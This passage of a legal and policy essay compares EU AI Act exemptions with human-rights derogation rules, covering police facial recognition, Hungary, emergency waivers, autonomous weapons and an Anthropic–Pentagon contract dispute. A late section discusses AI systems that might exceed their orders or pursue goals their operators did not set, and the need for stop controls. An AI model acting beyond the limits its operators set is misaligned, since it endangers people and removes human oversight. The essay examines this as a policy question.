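Article 5(1)(h) lists the permitted aims and sets a threshold for those that could be read broadly. A threat to someone's life or safety must be specific, substantial and imminent. A terrorist threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, wording that closely follows the data retention judgments. A suspect's crime must be on the Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that police may not use the technology to identify a shoplifter or scan a crowd without a particular target. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of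 a banned use in which police install face-matching cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people.

Article 5(2) sets out most of the necessity and proportionality test. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting. They must consider the seriousness, likelihood and scale of both the harm that would occur without the system and the consequences for everyone concerned of using it. Before they start, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* confirms that they may register it later in urgent cases, but Article 5 makes no such exception for the rights assessment.

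The judge or independent authority may approve a request to use live facial recognition only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The use must also be limited to the time, place and people strictly necessary. After a match, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output, so an officer has to check the match before making an arrest.

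A Verfassungsblog post warns that "targeted" is vague here too, because it could include people who are not suspects in any investigation. This is partly intended, since a missing child is not a suspect. The risk is greater when police invoke a terrorist threat, because the Act does not require the person sought to be suspected of a particular crime. The judge's duty to limit whom police may look for is the main protection against a long list of vaguely suspicious people.

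Police also need the national law that the Act requires. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that each state may adopt the exceptions for all of the aims, some of them or none. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* adds that a state may ban all live use by police and extend the ban to companies and other public bodies.

Outsiders can't easily tell which states have legislated. A state must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish a list. The Act also sets no date for the Commission's first annual report. National regulators will supply the figures, including the number of requests judges decided and the results. The reports must leave out sensitive operational data, so readers may learn that judges in one country approve every request but not whether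 the requests were justified.

### What an authorising judge would have to weigh

Invented but plausible numbers show how much depends on the details of a request. Suppose 50,000 people pass the cameras in a railway station in a day, and the police have a watchlist of 1,000 suspects. Comparing every face with every photograph takes 50 million comparisons. If the software wrongly reports a match once in a million comparisons, it will produce about 50 false alerts.

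Suppose also that five people on the list pass through, and that the software recognises 80 per cent of the listed people it scans. It will correctly flag four of them. Of the 54 people it flags in total, 50 will be misidentified, even though the false-match rate is only one in a million.

The police could set the software to require a closer match. It might then make a false match only once in ten million comparisons, but recognise only 60 per cent of the listed people. Alternatively, the police could look for a single suspect. The table gives the average results over many repetitions of each operation.

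| Request | False alerts per day | Correct alerts per day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 suspects, normal setting | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| 1,000 suspects, stricter setting | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| One suspect, with a 50% chance of passing through | 0.05 | 0.4 | 89% |
| One suspect, with a 1% chance of passing through | 0.05 | 0.008 | 14% |

The two requests for a single suspect use the same software on the same crowd, and differ only in how much the police know about the suspect's plans. A judge can therefore test whether the scan suits its aim by asking why the police expect the suspect at this station today. A tip from a reliable informant could make an otherwise speculative request defensible.

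The stricter setting is relevant to necessity because it would spare 45 people a day from a false alert but miss, on average, one wanted person whom the normal setting would have caught. A judge might accept that if the list consists of robbery suspects, but not if the person missed could be about to plant a bomb. The judge should also ask whether officers with photographs, or a search of ticket records, could find the same people without scanning anyone's face.

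The errors may also fall unevenly. If a fifth of the crowd belongs to a group for which false matches are three times as common, the normal setting produces about 70 false alerts instead of 50, and 30 of them are for members of that group. A judge who saw only the average error rate would miss this disparity.

In real systems, poor lighting raises the number of mistakes, relatives resemble each other, and officers will dismiss some false alerts after a glance at the photograph. At every setting, the software still scans 50,000 faces, nearly all of which belong to people the police have no interest in. The judge has to decide whether finding the suspect justifies both that intrusion and the mistaken stops.

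Article 5 doesn't require police to include a false-match rate in a request, and leaves the details to national law. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to document accuracy, but only from December 2027. Until then, a judge who wants accuracy figures may have to insist on them.

### Facial recognition for petty offences in Hungary

Hungary provided the first serious test of these limits. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and similar events under the country's 2021 child protection law. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, a survey of that year's legal developments, people who attend a banned event risk a fine of up to €500. Police may use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including attending a banned event.

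If the police do this live, they clearly break the AI Act. An offence punishable by a small fine falls far below the four-year threshold, and a peaceful march does not threaten anyone's life. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and would be "the first big test" for the Commission.

The Commission was more cautious, saying that legality would depend on whether police matched faces in real time or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three organisations argue that the Hungarian rules amount to real-time use. They asked the Commission to begin infringement proceedings, which can lead to a case before the EU's Court of Justice.

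The distinction matters because Article 5 does not cover searches of recorded footage. The AI Act's rules on those searches have not taken effect, so they cannot yet forbid anything. EDRi's guide therefore seems too optimistic when it argues that police may not search recordings either until their state has adapted its law to the Act, which would make the practice "de-facto banned" for now. In the meantime, data protection law and the right to assemble are better grounds for a challenge.

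The Act counts short delays as real time so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say how long a short delay is. If officers filmed a march in the afternoon and searched the recording that evening, they could fairly argue that the ban did not apply, although the marchers would have as much reason to stay at home as if the search were live.

In Hungary, Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in 2026, and police accepted that year's Budapest Pride. But the old provisions were still in force that June and could be used to harass marchers, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). On 13 October parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law, as Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*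 (2026) reports. This removes the main legal ground for banning Pride but does not by itself end the facial recognition power, which parliament created in separate laws and which covers every petty offence.

The police exception therefore gave Hungary's critics a precise rule to cite, but the election arguably did more for the marchers than the AI Act did. The Act's limits depend on someone enforcing them against an unwilling government.

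### The same cameras in an intelligence service

If an intelligence service runs the 1,000-name search in the railway station exclusively for national security, the AI Act imposes none of these conditions. The Act therefore does not require anyone to work out how many of the alerts will be wrong, which in this example is 50 of 54. Only human rights law and national law still restrict the service.

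Hungary could not have avoided Article 5 simply by assigning facial recognition at the Pride march to its intelligence service. Fining people for attending a banned event does not protect the basic structures of the state, so it would not count as national security under the EU court's definition. Searching the same crowd for foreign agents might well count, and the Act would then not apply to the search, even if the service scanned every marcher.

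The reasoning in *A. and Others* is a good argument against such a complete exclusion, though not a legal ground for striking it down, because the AI Act does not derogate from a Convention right. Britain detained one group of suspects but not another that posed the same threat. The AI Act similarly regulates only one group of camera operators, though both groups can misidentify the same passenger. Governments have a better reason for this difference than Britain had, since an intelligence service may need to hide whom it is looking for. That need could justify a secret application to a judge and a confidential report, but it does not explain why the service should be free to use the software without knowing how often it is wrong.

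## Time limits and notification

A court can test whether a security measure is necessary only if someone challenges the measure. Human rights treaties make this easier by requiring states to give notice when they derogate. A state must notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe under Article 15(3) of the European Convention, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations under Article 4(3) of the Covenant. Both officials pass the notice on to the other member states.

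### What the notice must contain

A notice under the European Convention is usually a letter with copies of the emergency laws and an explanation of their purpose. The Convention sets no deadline. According to the Guide of the European Court of Human Rights, Ireland gave notice soon enough in 1957, when it waited twelve days after its measures took effect. Britain waited too long in Cyprus, at three months, as did the Greek military government, which took four months and failed to send all the relevant texts.

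The Covenant is stricter, because a state must inform the other parties "immediately" and name the provisions it is departing from. In General Comment 29, the UN Human Rights Committee also asks for full documentation and a new notice whenever the state extends the emergency, according to an International Law Association report on states of emergency. The Strasbourg court has accepted notices that named no articles, at least where neither side objected.

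If a state gives no official and public notice, it cannot rely on Article 15, so the Convention binds it in full. In *Brogan v. the United Kingdom* (1988), for example, police in Northern Ireland had held terrorism suspects for between four and six days without bringing them before a judge. No derogation was in force, and the Court found a violation. The government kept the detention power and derogated within a month. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), which concerned detentions of similar length, the Court accepted the derogation and found no violation.

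A notice also commits the government to a particular claim. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey detained people under an ordinary criminal provision that its emergency laws had not changed, and the Court did not let Turkey use the derogation to excuse detentions that lacked factual evidence. Once the notice is public, other governments can question the claim, and the Court can check whether the notice was adequate even if nobody asks it to. Researchers can use the notices to see how often governments derogate and for how long.

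### Forty-five derogations

*Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wallace, 2020) lists all 45 derogations in the Council of Europe's records from 1949 to September 2020. Those that had ended lasted 1,437 days on average, or about four years. The longest, for Northern Ireland, lasted 11,025 days, from 1954 to 1984.

The average overstates the length of a typical derogation, since the median in the same data is 567 days. The United Kingdom made 17 of the 45 derogations, 13 of them for colonies and protectorates. Its derogations lasted about seven years on average, while those of all other countries averaged less than two. Wallace also counts from the first emergency measure, so the figure for Malaya begins in 1948, five years before the Convention came into force. The eight pandemic derogations that had ended by September 2020 lasted 60 to 184 days.

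Some notices came very late. The Isle of Man introduced detention powers in December 1990, but Britain did not notify the Council of Europe until November 1998. For Aden and Mauritius, Britain sent notice after the emergency measures had ended. Wallace found that Britain faced no consequences for the eight-year delay. Governments have since become more punctual, and seven of the ten pandemic notices arrived within eight days.

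Vague notices are still common, and they make it hard to judge whether a government has gone too far because readers have to guess which rights it has suspended. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France said only that its measures "may involve a derogation" and did not name any articles. Four of the ten pandemic notices also named none, and Serbia did not translate its measures into an official language of the Council of Europe. Jovičić (2020), in *COVID-19 restrictions on human rights in the light of the case-law*, could say only that Armenia "appears to be limiting" freedom of movement, property, assembly and the press.

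### Governments that gave no notice

Almost none of the notices concern military operations. Russia did not derogate for its war in Chechnya, and no European state derogated for the interventions in the Balkans in 1999, Iraq in 2003 or Libya in 2011. Ukraine's derogation of 2015 is the only one Wallace found for an international armed conflict. Governments may have believed that the Convention did not apply abroad, or that the law of armed conflict replaced it. Russia may also have feared that a derogation would make its opponents look legitimate.

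This was expensive for Britain. In *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the Court held that Britain had violated the right to liberty by detaining people in Iraq without trial, and the government later settled hundreds of claims. Wallace argues that a derogation would have prevented many of them. But in *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the Court interpreted the right to liberty in light of the Geneva Conventions and accepted that a state may hold prisoners of war, and civilians who threaten security, without derogating. A defence ministry therefore has less reason to send a notice of derogation.

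Governments responded differently to the pandemic, though they faced much the same threat. The International Law Association cites a count in which 107 states declared an emergency at home but only 31 notified an international treaty body. In Europe, the strictness of a country's restrictions does not explain whether it derogated. The United Kingdom did not derogate, even though England barred people from leaving home without a reasonable excuse. Estonia had no such rule but derogated from seven provisions, including the right to a fair trial.

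Part of the difference is technical. Britain never joined the protocol that protects freedom of movement, so it had less to derogate from. The legal scholar Başak Çalı, whom Wallace cites, points to national law, since Latvia and Estonia have emergency procedures that fit the treaties well, while Austria and Sweden lack clear ones. Belgium and Lithuania considered derogating but decided that the Convention's ordinary limitation clauses covered their measures. The UN Human Rights Committee had recommended relying on such clauses where possible, so a missing notice does not prove that a government was evading scrutiny.

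It is less clear that notices change what courts decide. The International Law Association reports that neither the UN Human Rights Committee nor the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has ever accepted an emergency measure as justified under a derogation clause. *Brannigan* shows that a notice could once change the outcome at the European Court of Human Rights, but that court has become stricter, and the Association thinks a notice would now change the outcome of few cases. International bodies also take a real emergency into account even when the state has not derogated.

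The Association sees easier monitoring as the main advantage of notices, but a monitor that relies on them will mostly watch the governments that cooperate. From 1996 to 2016, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights gave special scrutiny in its annual report to states that had declared an emergency. Since 2017 it has also been able to include states that have not declared one. AI legislators could make notice a condition of any exemption, so that an agency that sent none would still be bound by the law, and could let a regulator ask about uses that nobody had reported.

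### Powers that outlast the emergency

Wallace's most serious criticism is that governments keep emergency powers after the emergency has ended. Long emergencies are common outside Europe. Egypt's lasted from 1981 to 2012 and Syria's from 1963 to 2011. Ireland was officially in a state of emergency for almost 56 years, until 1995, but its two derogations from the European Convention lasted less than six years in total. A government can therefore end its derogation on time and still keep its emergency in force at home.

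A government can also make emergency powers permanent by moving them into ordinary law. France extended its state of emergency repeatedly after November 2015 and ended its derogation on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, it had introduced an ordinary law containing many of the same powers, including those to close places of worship and confine people to a particular area. These powers no longer depended on the state of emergency, so a time limit on the emergency did not restrict them.

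The British rules on holding terrorism suspects without charge show a similar drift. A 1984 law described as temporary set the limit at seven days. In 2000 Parliament extended the power to the whole country, though it required a judicial authority to approve longer detention. It doubled the limit to 14 days in 2003. The House of Commons rejected a government proposal for 90 days in 2005, but Parliament raised the limit to 28 days in 2006, subject to annual review. Parliament returned the limit to 14 days in 2012. This was the only increase it reversed, and the annual review may have helped.

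The European Court discourages permanent emergencies to some extent, though it does not require an emergency to be temporary. It reads Article 15(3) as requiring a state to keep its measures under constant review. In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), the Court said it must apply the strict necessity test more stringently as an emergency loses intensity.

MacDonald and Mangan had proposed letting states ask the Court for an opinion before adopting emergency measures. Wallace doubts that governments in a hurry would use this procedure. A measure the Court had approved might also prove oppressive in practice, and the approval could then discourage victims from complaining.

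Wallace would instead add a protocol to the Convention under which emergency measures would have to expire on a fixed date and an independent national body would review both the threat and the response. Notices would have to name the rights affected and describe the measures, and a late notice would itself violate the Convention. The Strasbourg court would mainly check that the national review worked. The International Law Association would also have notices include an end date.

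A fixed expiry date forces someone to decide openly whether to keep an exceptional power, although it would not have stopped France from moving its powers into ordinary law. It works better if renewal requires new evidence. For an AI system, an exemption could end after a set period, such as the one year that some US environmental laws allow, or as soon as the supplier substantially changes the system. An agency that wanted to renew it would have to explain why it still could not complete the tests.

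### Article 46 step by step

The waiver in Article 46 of the AI Act has several of these features. Suppose a dam breaks and a regional civil protection agency wants to use a new program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. This is a high-risk use, and the supplier has not finished the conformity assessment.

The agency or the supplier must send a reasoned request to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale. The permitted grounds, according to activemind.legal's *Article 46*, are exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, and the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The flood clearly qualifies. The industrial assets ground is less clear, since a government might use it to protect an important factory from commercial trouble as well as from sabotage.

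The permission covers a specific system in one country and lasts for a limited period while the supplier completes the assessment. The supplier must do this "without undue delay", but Article 46 sets no maximum period, so a regulator could allow three weeks or a year, depending on the reasons given.

The agency may be unable to wait even for a quick answer. Article 46(2) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets police and civil protection authorities start using a system without permission in an urgent case, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or afterwards, without undue delay. Article 46 sets no deadline in hours, although police who use live facial recognition must make their request within 24 hours.

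If the regulator refuses, the agency must stop using the program at once and discard all its output. Deleting the program's rankings does not undo decisions already based on them, such as sending an ambulance to one street before another. Refusal therefore protects people mainly from further use, and does much less for anyone the program has already harmed.

If the regulator finds that the program meets the Act's substantive requirements and grants permission, it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. It need not share sensitive operational data about police work. If nobody objects, the permission counts as justified. If someone does, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If the Commission decides it is not, the regulator must withdraw it.

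This procedure gives other governments more power than a derogation notice does, because an objection leads to a binding decision within the EU's own system. But it relies on them to act quickly. A Portuguese regulator has little reason to study a Polish flood response in its first two weeks, and silence counts as approval. In police cases, the notice leaves out operational details that an objector may need. Article 46 does not require anyone to publish the notice, so the people whose calls the program ranks may never hear of it.

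Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report by a group that monitors European policing, finds it highly doubtful that any AI system is effective enough to justify bypassing normal procedures. The flood example suggests that this is too sweeping, because a program that found the most urgent calls even slightly faster could save lives. Still, the agency should have to show that the program is likely to do better than its experienced dispatchers, since an untested program could easily do worse.

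Police forces and civil protection agencies will not need the waiver until the assessment duty begins in December 2027. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 46 itself. The layout in Prighter's *Article 46* shows that the article belongs to a section of the Act that the amendment left in place.

### Weaker notice and longer deadlines

Public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk system will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start, and send the results to the regulator. Under Article 27(3), they may be exempt from sending the results when a regulator has granted a waiver under Article 46(1). The flood agency would still have to make the assessment, but perhaps nobody outside would see it. The exemption is hard to defend as an emergency measure, because sending a finished document takes very little time. The legislators could have allowed the agency to send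 it a month late, but they set no later deadline.

Article 49(4) weakens a different form of notice, the EU's public database of high-risk AI systems. Suppliers must register most high-risk systems there, and public bodies must register their use of them. Entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum or border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can read. For these entries, the supplier does not have to describe the data the system uses or how it works, and the public body does not have to include a summary of its rights assessment.

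Police have a fair argument for keeping some entries from the public, since a smuggler could learn which border crossings use which tools, but that doesn't justify leaving out how the system works from the version regulators see. Statewatch obtained a document that helps to explain such exceptions. In it, the European Clearing Board, an informal group of police officers from EU countries, credits its own lobbying with "important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the duty to publish the systems that police use.

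The hidden register is still much better than no register, because a regulator can see that a border agency has a particular system, identify its supplier and ask for the missing documents. The 2026 amendment simplified a separate set of entries, for systems in a listed high-risk area that the supplier judges harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk duties. The supplier must still document that judgment, and regulators can ask to see the documentation.

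Under *Article 111*, AI components of the EU's large migration, border and police databases do not have to comply until 31 December 2030 if they are in service before 2 August 2027. *Annex X*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these databases, including the Schengen Information System, which border guards and police use to share alerts about people and objects. The recitals of the 2026 amendment explain changes to the transition for other existing systems but mention none for these databases, so both dates appear to stand.

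The Act's prohibitions already apply to the databases, and officials must take its other requirements into account whenever they evaluate one, so Statewatch overstates the delay when it calls it a total exemption until 2030. But the delay still matters, because eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the databases, is building tools that profile travellers and assess the risk they pose. If one of these tools wrongly flags a traveller in 2029, the Act's rules on accuracy and human oversight may not protect them.

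The transition for other older systems is also more generous than it first appears, because it covers a whole type and model, according to Recital 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can sell more units on the same terms as long as the design does not change significantly. A police force could therefore buy an old model in 2029, and neither it nor the supplier would have to comply until August 2030.

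At least these deadlines do not depend on an agency's view of its own needs. The duties begin on a set date unless legislators change it, which is a real risk because the EU has already postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems once.

| Provision | Who must be told | When the carve-out ends |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation under Article 15 of the European Convention | The Council of Europe, which informs the other states; the notice is public | When the emergency no longer requires it |
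| AI Act, Article 46: early use of a high-risk system | The Commission and the other member states | After a limited period, with no fixed maximum |
| AI Act, Article 27(3): unsent rights assessment | Nobody | No date set |
| AI Act, Article 49(4): hidden registration | The Commission and certain national regulators | Never |
| AI Act, Article 111: EU migration and police databases | Nobody | 31 December 2030 |
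| AI Act, Article 2(3): military, defence and national security | Nobody | Never |

The flood agency must justify its request, and the regulator may have to withdraw its permission if another government objects. The AI Act does not require an intelligence service to notify anyone if it installs an untested system in 2026 exclusively for national security. The service could still be using the system in 2046 without having assessed it.

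An intelligence service could not publish its notices as a derogating state does, because they might reveal whom it was watching. It could instead send a confidential, dated notice to a security-cleared supervisor, stating which duty it was departing from and why. The supervisor could later compare the notice with what the service did. An expiry date on the exemption would reveal nothing to foreign spies, and it would require the service to re-examine a system it might otherwise never test.

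## Rules that no emergency can suspend

Requiring a notice and an expiry date makes it harder for a government to depart from a duty quietly or indefinitely. But human rights treaties allow no departure from a few duties, called the non-derogable core, however serious the emergency. An AI law could have a similar core, which would bind armies and intelligence services even if legislators had exempted them from the rest of the law.

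### The protected rights

Article 15(2) of the European Convention protects four rights from derogation, and three later protocols protect two more in the states that have joined them. Article 4(2) of the Covenant protects seven, and an optional protocol adds freedom from the death penalty.

| Protection | European Convention | Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Right to life | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes, against arbitrary killing |
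| No torture or inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes, including experiments on people without their consent |
| No slavery or servitude | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment for an act that was not a crime at the time | Yes | Yes |
| No prison for failing to fulfil a contract | No | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | No | Yes |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | No | Yes |
| No death penalty | Under two protocols | Under an optional protocol |
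| No second trial for the same offence | Under one protocol | No |

Neither list includes privacy, liberty or free speech, so a government that faces a real emergency may restrict all three more than usual.

A right on the list can still have exceptions. The European Court of Human Rights explains in its Guide that the ordinary exceptions to the right to life continue during an emergency. Police may still use lethal force if it is absolutely necessary to defend someone, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot. Apart from lawful acts of war, an emergency gives the state no new permission to kill. The ban on torture has no exceptions at any time.

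General Comment 29, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 4, gives two reasons for listing a right as one that governments can never suspend. First, governments never need to suspend some rights. A country at war gains nothing by jailing people who cannot fulfil a contract, or by forcing them to give up their religion. Second, some violations are too grave to permit even if they might help. The ban on torture applies even if torture sometimes saves lives, as interrogators have often claimed. The Committee links this second group to peremptory norms, rules of international law so fundamental that no treaty or emergency can override them.

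The Committee treated the list in Article 4(2) as incomplete, concluding that no emergency can justify taking hostages, punishing whole communities or abandoning the presumption of innocence either. It also protected the court procedures on which the listed rights depend. A detainee must always be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether the detention is lawful, and only a court may convict someone of a crime.

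*Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) shows that a ban on torture does little to protect prisoners without procedures that bring them before a judge. Police in south-east Turkey held a man for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge, and tortured him. Turkey had derogated from the right to liberty, but the European Court held that the emergency did not require holding him that long without judicial control.

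An AI law would face the same problem. If legislators banned a use of AI but exempted an agency from keeping records of what its systems did, nobody could show that the agency had violated the ban. The duty to keep records would therefore have to be as hard to suspend as the ban.

### War without a derogation

Governments do not derogate for missions abroad, so the Court has had to decide how the Convention applies in a war without a derogation. Its most important ruling on this is *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* of 9 July 2025, a case in which Russia had not derogated. The ruling covers Russia's conduct in Ukraine from 2014 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

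The judges found many violations, including indiscriminate attacks, executions, torture and the transfer of Ukrainian children to Russia. They interpreted the Convention's rights in light of the law of armed conflict. Giorgi Nakashidze, writing for Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court, calls the judgment a milestone in the Court's use of that law.

The judgment also narrowed the gap that *Georgia v. Russia (II)* had left in the Convention's coverage of active fighting. The Court held that Russia's planned attacks on Ukraine brought their victims within Russia's jurisdiction, so an army can no longer assume that the Convention stops applying once fighting begins.

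In their finding on MH17, the judges thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They still held Russia responsible for the deaths because it had not taken the steps needed to identify targets accurately. An army that let an untested program choose its targets would be open to the same criticism, even though the AI Act would not apply.

Rules that remain binding throughout a war do not protect people from a government that ignores them. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and does not carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

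### Could the AI Act's bans be a core?

Most of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act already hold in any emergency for everyone the Act covers. A regulator can let a flood agency use an unassessed program under Article 46, but no regulator can authorise social scoring, however urgent the reason. But none of the bans apply to uses that Article 2(3) excludes. Legislators could extend the bans to those uses, though only some of the bans would pass at least one of the Committee's two tests.

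The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personality, if the rating leads to either of two results. The first is bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An intelligence service does this whenever it vets an applicant, because it looks at personal debts. It could fairly say that it needs to, since debts make people easier to bribe. The second is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. No service needs to treat people unjustifiably, so this half of the ban could bind everyone.

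The ban on manipulation covers deceptive or subliminal techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A complete ban would fail the first test, because armies have always deceived their enemies and the law of armed conflict allows many forms of deception. A narrower rule could forbid governments from using AI to covertly manipulate their own voters. No emergency requires such manipulation, and the Covenant's protection of free thought, which states cannot suspend, offers some support for the rule.

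A ban on scraping the internet for faces is harder to include in the core. Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI, a search engine built on scraped photographs, in March 2022, partly to identify dead soldiers. A country under invasion evidently found the tool useful, though that may not justify collecting billions of photographs of other people. The harm is serious, but it is closer to the harms that proportionality normally deals with than to torture or slavery. Live facial recognition is also a matter for proportionality, and a ban on it cannot be in the core, because the Act itself lets police use it in some cases.

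The newest ban, on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, looks like the easiest case, but investigators can have a lawful use for such material. Since 2020, German law has let undercover investigators, with a court's approval, use computer-generated abuse images to enter online forums that demand such material from new members. Legislators could keep this exception and still put the rest of the ban in the core, as the treaties do with the right to life.

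### Nuclear launch

No treaty requires a human to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia had not. These are political statements that a later government could drop without breaking a treaty.

A government might claim it needs automatic launch if it feared a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose, though it seems to have left the final step to officers in a bunker. The claim is weak for countries with missile submarines, which can survive an attack and wait for orders, but stronger for a country with a few vulnerable missiles on land.

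A mistake would be grave enough to settle the question even for that country. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A system that launched on sensor readings alone could have killed millions of people, most of them outside the country that built it. Human control over launch is therefore the clearest example of a rule that belongs in the core for the second reason. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, since no nuclear power would let foreigners inspect its launch systems.

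### Autonomous weapons

A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human decision would fail the first test. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has instead proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate.

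The ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons has a stronger claim to be a rule that no emergency can suspend than the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Commanders can't distinguish soldiers from civilians with a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict. Governments disagree much more about the ban on weapons that target people, because some expect software to identify enemy soldiers more reliably than frightened recruits do.

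Diplomats have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. But the members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

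*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, an alternative wording had replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". During the last night, supporters of a treaty offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and then proposed that states settle the instrument's legal force later. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

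A group of experts will work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from Russia and the United States. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that both countries keep a veto and that others will have to pursue binding rules elsewhere.

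Governments agreed treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 without Russia or the United States. The mine ban shows how fragile such bans can be. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. These governments had concluded that they needed mines, so a ban that rests mainly on the belief that a weapon is militarily useless may not survive a change in the threat.

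### Keeping a system under its operators' control

A duty to keep an AI system under its operators' control differs from the other candidates because it protects the state that must comply. An army has no use for a weapon that does not follow orders, or for a planning system that pursues goals its operators did not set. The danger is real, and neither side in the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed that large language models can behave in ways their makers did not intend, or that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

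The AI Act contains a civilian version of this duty. Once its rules on high-risk systems take effect, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A defence ministry could object that a literal stop button is impossible on some weapons. It may not be possible to recall a missile, and a drone may lose its radio link when the enemy jams it. A remote off-switch could also help an enemy who learned to use it.

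The duty would have to be worded differently for military systems. A drone that lost its radio link could still be under control if it stayed within the area, time and list of targets its operators had set, and broke off its mission when it could not stay within those limits. This wording seems to pass the first test, because no emergency requires a system that exceeds its orders.

A desperate government might accept some risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were losing a war. No rule could demand certainty that the system will stay under control, so the rules that cannot be suspended would have to be more modest, such as duties to test whether the system obeys its limits and to withdraw it if it does not. A ministry would probably do this without a law in quiet times, but commanders and contractors in a hurry may cut corners, and an uncontrolled system could harm neighbouring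 countries that never agreed to the risk.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the law sets no limit, a supplier can try to set one in its contract. Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, did so with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work permitted analysing foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

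In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

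The Pentagon held that the armed forces must be able to use the software they buy for every lawful purpose, and that no supplier may veto operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation, and said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call it in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to that operation and could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

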